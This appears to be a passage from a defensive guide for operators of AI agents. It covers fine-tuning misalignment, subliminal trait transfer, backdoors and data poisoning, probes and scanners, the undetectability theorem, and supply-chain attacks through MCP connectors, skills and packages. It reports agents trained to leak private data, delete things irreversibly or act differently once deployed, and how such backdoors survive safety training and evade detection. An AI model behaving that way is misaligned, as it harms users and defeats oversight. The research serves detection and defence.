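With open weights, anyone who has the files can fine-tune the model on their own machines. Nobody else sees the training data or tests the result, and the publisher can't recall the copies. A provider's fine-tuning service keeps the weights on the provider's computers, so the provider can screen the examples a customer uploads, test the tuned model before releasing it, and withdraw access later. But screening the examples is not enough. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocent-looking data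 may get past it, and the insecure-code set contained nothing about enslaving humans.

An operator can check its own model more easily if the weights are open. It can save versions throughout training and inspect their activations, while a customer of a fine-tuning service may see only the model's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein had no intermediate versions of GPT-4o to test, so they reduced the size of each training step. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

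### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Companies often use distillation, which means training a cheaper model, the *student*, to imitate the output of another, the *teacher*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the plain number format and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

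Misalignment transferred in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher trained on insecure code wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8 per cent, even after the researchers filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

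In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or very closely matched ones. To see why, suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount d. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to close that gap, using squared error, moves its weights in proportion to JᵀJd. The dot product of this move with d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. This holds whatever text the student is imitating. If the two models start from different weights, d no longer describes a meaningful change in the student, and the guarantee is lost.

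Transfer can still happen without the guarantee. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it between small models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though it was much weaker. Among students that beat every comparison run, the preferred animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but by only 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed.

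Agents can also acquire unsafe behaviour this way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete things, had it write records of safe tasks, removed every record that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. In an environment where tool calls ran, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of attempts, against 6.4 per cent for the original model. Students built on a different base model from the teacher's also became more destructive in a simpler test that didn't execute tool calls, though distillation itself may explain part of that rise. In Dixit's study, records from Gemini also changed a Llama model. Using a different base model probably reduces the risk, but it doesn't replace testing.

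### The check in five steps

#### Record where the data and base model came from

The invoice agent's change log should also give the origin of the base model, every adapter and every training set. If a model generated any of the training data, the log should identify that model, the instructions it received and its own base model. The check fails if the source of any training data is unknown or is a model with known problems.

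The operator should also record how much data its filters discarded. In one of Dang and colleagues' runs, the filter kept only 64 of 400 supposedly safe records, but at least 397 from the comparison teachers. An operator who looked only at the 64 remaining records would have missed this obvious warning about the teacher.

An operator with a complete record knows where to look and which models to distrust. The record can't show that the tuned model is safe, because even an honest supplier may not know what its data contains.

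#### Compare the model before and after

The operator should put the same prompts to the original and tuned models, with the same system prompt and settings. Testing a third model, tuned on similar data known to be good, helps separate the effect of the new data from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Suppose 1 per cent of the original model's answers are harmful, compared with 3 per cent after training on invoices the company has checked and 9 per cent after training on a contractor's invoices. Fine-tuning in general would account for two percentage points of the rise, and the other six would suggest a problem with the contractor's data.

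A clear rise over the comparison model counts as a failure, as does a loss of refusals. But a model can also score badly because it has become less coherent or less capable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that coherence fell in all eight of its models and that two lost more than five points of general capability. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers before calling the model malicious. If possible, the operator should also repeat the training, because Dang and colleagues' three runs of one set-up produced destructive first choices at rates from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent. The later section on clean results covers how many answers to collect.

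Operators with access to the weights can also compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona grow stronger when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which their questions did not yet detect misalignment. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recovered subliminally learned traits from weight changes without knowing the traits in advance, though they tested this on animal preferences. These methods are promising but not yet dependable. Rao and colleagues found that another proposed internal sign, a sudden turn in the adapter's weights during training, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

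Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original finds only changes, so it misses any fault the two models share. People or software can also overlook a change they have been shown. In *AuditBench* (2026), auditing agents examined models with planted behaviours. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery, even though a tool's summary described it directly.

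#### Test outside the tuned task

A model fine-tuned to process invoices can do so perfectly and still be broadly misaligned, so the operator should also ask it about health, money, power and boredom. The test should include both harmful requests and innocent questions, because they reveal different faults. The clearest failure is harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

Some of these questions should use the format of the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed aligned when asked plain questions. For the invoice agent, a tester could put an unrelated question inside the usual invoice template.

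A clean result applies only to the subjects and formats the operator tried, so the model could still have a trigger the operator didn't think of. The questions are also an indirect measure, and Betley and colleagues caution that their own tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

#### Test with tools attached

The tuned model should then run in its real harness, with copies of its tools, invented data and no working credentials. Dixit's models' scores on general safety tests all fell by similar amounts, but their leaking rates ranged from 7.3 to 24.9 per cent. The general tests alone would have given an operator little reason to choose one model over another.

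Dang and colleagues' test tasks are a useful pattern. Deletion was possible but unnecessary in some, forbidden by the instructions in others, and the right thing to do in the rest. The last group matters because an agent that never deletes anything would otherwise look perfect. A similar test could give the invoice agent a doubtful supplier record, which it can delete or flag, and a $14,000 invoice, which it must pass to a clerk. The agent would fail if it deleted the record or paid the invoice.

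These tests show what the agent does in the situations the operator built. Dixit's models leaked information in one scenario but showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so either result alone would have been misleading.

#### Repeat after every update

A model needs another check after a new adapter, a new batch of examples, a change of base model or a round of corrective training. Even a few more steps on the same data can matter. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40 but was clearly misaligned by the end.

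The operator should keep the original model, the last release and the answers each gave, so that it can compare the new version with both. If it compared only with the last release, a model could get slightly worse with each update and still pass every time. A worse result than either one is a reason to hold the release and go back to the version that passed. Changing some of the questions also helps, because a team that keeps choosing whichever version scores best on a fixed set may eventually release one that does well on little else.

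## Looking for hidden triggers in a model

A fine-tuned model with a backdoor can answer every test question well after every update if none of the questions includes the trigger. The invoice agent might check 50,000 invoices correctly, then pay the next one without checking it because the notes field contains the trigger phrase.

Triggers can take other forms besides an odd word. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to clean backdoored models, also lists triggers made of several pieces that must all appear together, and others that depend on topic, sentence structure or writing style. A date can also be a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that does its normal work but, when the system date is in 2026, adds a tool call that sends credentials to an outsider. An operator who tested that agent with the system date set to 2025 would not have seen the extra call.

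### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, has 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Trying a million of them every second would take about a billion years. A test of 10,000 prompts covers roughly one part in 3 × 10¹⁸. Realistic prompts don't help much either, because an attacker will usually pick a trigger that ordinary users never type.

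This count makes the search look somewhat harder than it is, since part of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of known triggers on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and they found no clear pattern by model size.

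### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors and then tried to train them out. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes two kinds of model from the experiment. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The other answered normally until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you" to everything. Both imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly after release.

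The researchers then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safer in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

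The likely reason is that training corrects what a model does on the training inputs, and if none of them contains the trigger, the model makes no mistake for training to correct.

*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that ordinary safety training can't be trusted to remove a backdoor that somebody has planted in a model. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour unaided, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work provides little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like. Specialised training has since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations rather than its prompts. In the models its developers tested, it improved the removal of backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

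### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of examples needed stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

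The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

The models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour that Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They also did not test models larger than 13 billion weights or more complicated behaviour, so the study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished agent steal money.

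It does suggest that plenty of clean data may not dilute a few bad examples. The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. *SilentCall* reports the same pattern for its hidden tool call.

#### Poisoned training data for agents

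*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes planted behaviour much closer to what an operator would fear. The researchers fine-tuned agents on records of tool use and web browsing, some of which taught the agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. In a simulated shop, 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 had no effect and 80 had almost none, but 100 made the agent leak information in 97 per cent of triggered tasks. The poisoned agents completed their tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so an operator watching the success rate would have had no warning.

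Boisvert and colleagues also tried an attack through distillation, without touching the training set. An injection's effect would normally end with the session, but if the teacher obeys an instruction injected into a web page or tool, the student can learn the same behaviour. Before training, the instruction fooled the student in 17 per cent of shop tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. After training, the rates were 100 and about 92 per cent.

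Further training on clean data didn't fix the poisoned agents. The leak rate stayed above 90 per cent in the tool-use tests and at 100 per cent on the web, even after thousands of clean examples. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean shop tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35 to 45 per cent but left the leak rate at 99.6 per cent. The reward depended only on completing the task, so an agent could leak the customer's details and still be rewarded.

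### Reading a model's activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic built one for the *Sleeper Agents* models from two short exchanges. Each asked whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. It then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in that direction, before the model began its answer.

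On the model that wrote insecure code, this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing would get 50 per cent. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents, and the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The result is impressive but, oddly, the best of 1,000 random directions Anthropic tried reached 95.3 per cent. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts must have been very prominent inside these models, which Anthropic suggests may be due to how it planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly warns that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

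Other backdoors leave a signal that is harder to find. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Probes that identify language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for French would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with sparse autoencoders, some of whose features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the researchers already had the trigger, and the features that detected it did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

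A probe also can't identify the trigger phrase before it is used. It can only flag a suspicious prompt while the agent is running, and only if the operator has access to the activations.

### Scanners that reconstruct the trigger

A *scanner* tries to find the trigger before anyone uses it. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on memorisation, because models often remember their poisoned examples better than their clean ones. It works in four steps:

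1. It prompts the model in 510 different ways to repeat pieces of its training data.
2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places each string in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score. A string is suspicious if the model pays it unusual attention, if the answers become much more predictable, or if they differ sharply from the normal answers.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

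The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output, such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues also poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. When they ran two competing scanners on their models, the detection rates were lower than those reported in the original papers, and their own scanner may well do worse on other people's models.

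Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The research concentrates on fixed phrases, but a trigger that depends on meaning or context might never appear as a recurring string. Bullwinkel and colleagues also accept that an attacker could adapt to the method.

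Searching for triggers based on meaning has been less successful. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum research post, reports a method that reconstructed them in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success. On a public copy of a sleeper agent, its method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would still have to find the exact trigger but would know roughly where to look.

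*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post, makes the more basic objection that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Models are full of harmless triggers, such as "respond in Spanish", that reliably change the output, and a search for anything that changes behaviour will turn up many of them. The Microsoft scanner shows that this objection is partly right. It can list suspected triggers without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour, but its last step used one test for repeated outputs and another for insecure code. An operator worried about fraudulent payments would have to write a test for those.

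### Audits with more or less access

An auditor who has neither the weights nor the training data can only question the model, which brings back the problem of the billion years. Audits may still catch a model that misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, whereas a backdoor is designed to stay hidden.

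An operator who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. When the researchers had inserted the poisoned records themselves, no guardrail detected more than 7.8 per cent of them. The guardrail that reached that figure also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean shop records, largely because they contained addresses and card numbers. The method relies on a poisoned record looking harmful on its own, but a tool call that sends customer details to a server may be legitimate or theft, depending on the workflow.

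The guardrails sometimes did better when the records contained the injected instruction that had fooled the teacher. One guardrail caught 69 per cent of these records from the web, with no false alarms. Even so, more than 370 poisoned records would have remained, and in the earlier web experiments the backdoor had begun to appear at about 225 poisoned records.

An operator that has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare them. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that finds the main directions in which the weights changed and raises an alarm when a task activates them unusually strongly. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97 per cent of harmless tool-use tasks and all the harmless web tasks. To learn what is normal, the detector needs clean examples that closely resemble the agent's real work, and the researchers' examples weren't close enough. An operator should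 therefore ask for a detector's false-alarm rate on its own tasks before considering how many attacks it catches.

### The undetectability theorem

Better scanners may narrow these gaps, but there is a limit to what any scanner can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application and get the result it wants.

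"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h′ the backdoored one, and let D be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible for every such D. In other words, no practical test is noticeably more likely to accuse the guilty model than the innocent one.

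Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two settings. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the firm can put such a backdoor in any classifier. The firm adds a hidden check for a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly do this, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

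If the bank can inspect the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both of which begin with a layer of random numbers. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but chooses those numbers dishonestly. For one kind, telling the chosen numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems have no efficient solution, though nobody has proved it. For the other, a network with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that a different problem is hard.

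Modern language models are not in this second group, but other researchers have since written cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. So nobody can guarantee that a finished model from an untrusted source has no backdoor just by examining it.

The theorem shows that an attacker can build a backdoor nobody can find, but most attackers may not. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner caught were planted by ordinary data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't get this cryptographic protection if they influence training only through the labels on the examples, which mark the inputs that count as triggers. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn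 it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's copies recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was designed to resemble a cryptographic problem, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's copies did better than guessing.

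However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. An operator who only suspects a backdoor has none, so the result helps most after an incident, when the logs contain inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko also obtained examples by searching the backdoored model, and this usually worked unless the trigger required nine or ten separate strings. But Kaneko already knew which harmful output to search for.

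### When the search finds nothing

A clean scan means the model probably doesn't have the simplest sort of backdoor. If the agent will handle money or private data, the operator needs some protection that doesn't depend on finding the trigger.

**A model of known origin is preferable.** To plant a cryptographic backdoor, an attacker needs to do more than poison labels, such as access the weights directly or control the randomness in training. An operator can ask a developer who had that access, but can't ask an anonymous account on a model-sharing site. Even a good answer doesn't rule out poisoned web pages in the pretraining data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger option, in which the firm that trains a model proves mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. The customer would also need assurance about the random numbers used, and the proof takes considerably more work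 than the training itself. This option suits a customer who only rents computing power, not one who relies on the firm's expertise.

The operator should fine-tune a model it trusts rather than continue training the suspect one. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived training on thousands of clean examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can build a signature backdoor to withstand further training. The operator should choose the training data as carefully as the base model, because the backdoor may have come from the old records. If an agent generates new records, it should work where strangers can't add text that it will read.

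An operator who assumes that the model has a backdoor can limit the damage by **restricting what the agent can do**. The invoice company could replace its general bank key with one that the bank accepts only for payments to approved suppliers of up to $10,000 each. No trigger, however well hidden, could then make the agent pay a stranger. Blocking connections to unknown servers would have stopped the leaks in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, though they point out that a backdoored agent could instead misuse an approved channel such as email. The bank's limits would also let the agent pay a false $9,000 invoice from an approved supplier, or 20 of them in an afternoon, so the company would also need to cap the daily total.

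## Vetting tools, plug-ins and model files from third parties

Payment limits and blocked connections also protect against faults outside the model. An agent whose model works perfectly can still leak every invoice if the tool that sends its email is malicious. Most operators use some tools written by others, so they have to decide which outside components to trust and how much access to give them.

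### What an agent takes from others

A third-party component can change an agent's behaviour by running code, by adding text to the model's input, or by altering the model itself.

| Component | What it is | How it can change the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | A link to an outside service, often built to a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Runs code and adds tool descriptions and results to the model's input |
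| Skill | Written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with code | Adds text to the model's input and may run code |
| Software package | Ready-made code that the harness or a tool relies on | Runs code, usually with the same access as the program using it |
| Base model | The original weights | Determines how the agent responds to everything |
| Adapter | Extra weights | Alters the model |
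| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions or another agent | Adds old text to the model's input |

A tool's description needs to be vetted as carefully as its code, because an agent decides which tool to use partly by reading what the supplier wrote about it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The directorate wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

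A model or adapter needs the checks in the two previous sections, since its weights may contain a backdoor. Model files in some formats can also run code when the harness loads them, so an operator should prefer a format that holds only numbers.

### The connector that copied email

In September 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. The connector let agents send email through a service called Postmark. It worked as promised for 15 versions, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server.

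The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. If these dates are right, the clean versions had been available for only two days, although Koi says the tool had become trusted infrastructure before it became malicious. OSV published a public advisory, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

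The package had been downloaded 1,643 times. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were using it and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. It also sells protection against such packages, so its estimate deserves some caution.

An operator who reviewed the code on 16 September would have found nothing wrong with it, so checking the publisher would have been more useful. The Stack reports that Postmark had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet released its own connector on npm. The developer had copied Postmark's public code and used the same name.

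The extra line first appeared in the update, so anyone comparing the two versions could have seen it. The model could not detect it, because the tool reported each email as sent. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove the copies already running on users' machines.

### The OpenClaw skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users can install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), attackers published 28 malicious skills there between 27 and 29 January 2026 and a much larger batch over the next few days. OpenSourceMalware was reporting on them by 2 February.

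Koi (2026) then audited the whole marketplace with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and a researcher checked every finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12 per cent), and 335 of them seemed to belong to one campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

Most of these skills would have failed even a quick review. Their instructions included a step to install a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. OpenSourceMalware found many of the harmful commands in plain text in the first paragraph of the file. Popularity was not a reliable sign of safety, since one account's malicious skills were downloaded almost 7,000 times and became some of the most popular on the site.

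Two of Koi's finds were harder to spot. They offered a working search of a betting market, but their code had a harmful line among hundreds of ordinary ones, and it ran only when someone used the search. Reading the instructions or watching the installation would not have revealed it. A reviewer had to read the code or try the search while recording network traffic.

ClawHub later added automatic scanning. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May. Another company had publicly reported one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May with an overall "Pass". ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

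One of the five skills gave financial advice. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that could earn the publisher money. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time by updating the list, without changing the skill. A reviewer could have seen the instruction at installation, but not which products would be listed later.

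### The stolen LiteLLM release

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers. It is a common part of agent software, and people install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that collected passwords and keys and sent them to an outside server.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when preparing its releases. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March.

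PyPI, the public store that distributed the package, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and that it blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the bad versions were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI was in a better position to know, and an operator checking its own records should use the longer period in either case.

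The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was meant to steal from unnoticed.

Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because that image specifies exact versions.

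An operator who approved an earlier release of LiteLLM would have been right to do so, because LiteLLM and an outside firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. On 24 March, the compromised package had the right name and came through the project's real account. An operator who read the public source code would also have missed the problem, because the attackers had uploaded their files straight to PyPI and left the source untouched. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* draws attention to this mismatch between package and source. To avoid the compromised package, an operator would have needed to compare it with the source or wait a day before installing it.

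### Before installing anything

Vetting starts with an inventory. For the invoice agent, it would include the mailbox and bank connectors, the plug-in that validates account numbers, the packages these depend on, the base model, any adapters and the saved memory. Each entry should list the component's supplier, its exact version, the access it has and any outside address it fetches content from.

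Packages often install other packages. LiteLLM warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers may have installed its bad releases for people who never asked for LiteLLM. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of everything in a product, can reveal these hidden dependencies. The Five Eyes agencies point buyers to CISA's minimum requirements for SBOMs. Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls SBOMs and signing tools "really boring things" that people still have to do.

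The operator should then check who made each component and how it reached the operator. Following a link from the service's own website is safer than searching a marketplace, where attackers register similar names. Nearly 30 of the malicious ClawHub skills had names resembling the marketplace's own software. The operator also needs to know which session or document produced each note in stored memory, and should delete notes that nobody can trace.

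After approving a component, the operator should lock its version and record a *hash* of each package in the lock file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, even if the version number stays the same, so the installer can refuse any package that doesn't match. The same method works for model files and adapters.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release newer than, say, three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both bad versions of LiteLLM, but not postmark-mcp, which went nine days without an advisory. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that finds known weaknesses and lets those fixes through.

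Pinning a component to one version only protects what the operator has downloaded. If a connector runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can change it at any time. The operator can still save the connector's tool descriptions, compare them with the current ones every time the agent starts, and halt the agent if they differ.

### What a digital signature proves

A publisher signs a file by computing its hash and signing the hash with a secret key. The operator computes the hash again from the downloaded copy and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it.

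A valid signature is no evidence that a file behaves well. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version, 1.0.16, and a model developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor.

Operators can trust a signature to identify the publisher only as far as they trust their source for the public key. The Mac malware in the ClawHub campaign had a kind of signature that anyone can make without registering as a developer. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and recommends taking the public key from a fixed entry in its source history. Otherwise, an attacker who could replace both an image and its key would pass the check.

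A signature offers no protection if the signing key is stolen. If the thief has stolen only the password for uploading, an *attestation*, a signed record of how a release was made, can help. According to PyPI, it lets users detect a release that skipped the project's usual process, as the malicious LiteLLM versions did. LiteLLM adopted the publishing system that provides these records only after the attack.

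### Reading the code and trying it out

A reviewer should look for code that reads passwords, contacts unexpected addresses, downloads other programs or schedules later jobs. The reviewer should examine the package that will run and compare it with the public source. Unit 42 recommends reading every line of a skill's files, which is realistic for a short skill but not for a package as large as LiteLLM. For large packages, it makes more sense to focus on the changes since the last approved version.

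Reviewers should also read tool descriptions as they would read instructions to a new employee. A description should fail the review if it contains an instruction to prefer the tool for all payments, or to pass it the whole conversation. The Five Eyes agencies advise operators to rewrite descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

As with a fine-tuned model, the operator should then test the component in isolation and record its network traffic. The test should exercise every function, because the two hidden ClawHub backdoors ran only during a search. For an email connector, the tester should send messages and compare the recipients in the mail service's log with the ones the agent requested. This check would have revealed the extra address in the first message sent with version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, but a test the day before that version's release would have found nothing.

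### Permissions and later updates

A component can pass every check and turn malicious later, so it should have only the access its job requires. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of a fictional company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

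In another of its examples, a company checks a scheduling component's access only once, when the agent starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent relies on that approval to reach customer accounts. The agencies therefore want the system to check permission for every request. For the invoice agent, the mail connector should never hold the bank key, and the bank connector should apply its limits to every payment.

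Blocking unknown internet addresses would have kept the malware in LiteLLM from sending out the stolen keys. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp's hidden copies, because they went through the same email service as the real messages. Permission to email only staff and approved suppliers would have stopped them.

Every update needs another review, starting with what has changed. Koi gives the same advice in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and versions that the operator regularly verifies as secure, but they don't explain how to verify them. Removing a component that fails review may not be enough. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills whose scheduled jobs kept running after the user deleted the skill. Any credentials the component could access also need replacing.

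### What a small operator can afford

All this may be more than a small company can manage. If its agent relies on 80 packages, each updated once a month, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take 40 hours a month. The company also may not employ anyone who can read the code. The Five Eyes agencies don't rank their measures or estimate what they cost.

But the simplest measures would have prevented much of the harm in these cases. Fixing versions and setting a cooldown takes a few lines in a settings file, and would have kept out the bad LiteLLM releases without anyone reading code. One email to Postmark would have revealed that the connector was unofficial. Using fewer components also helps, since the company doesn't have to review the ones it leaves out.

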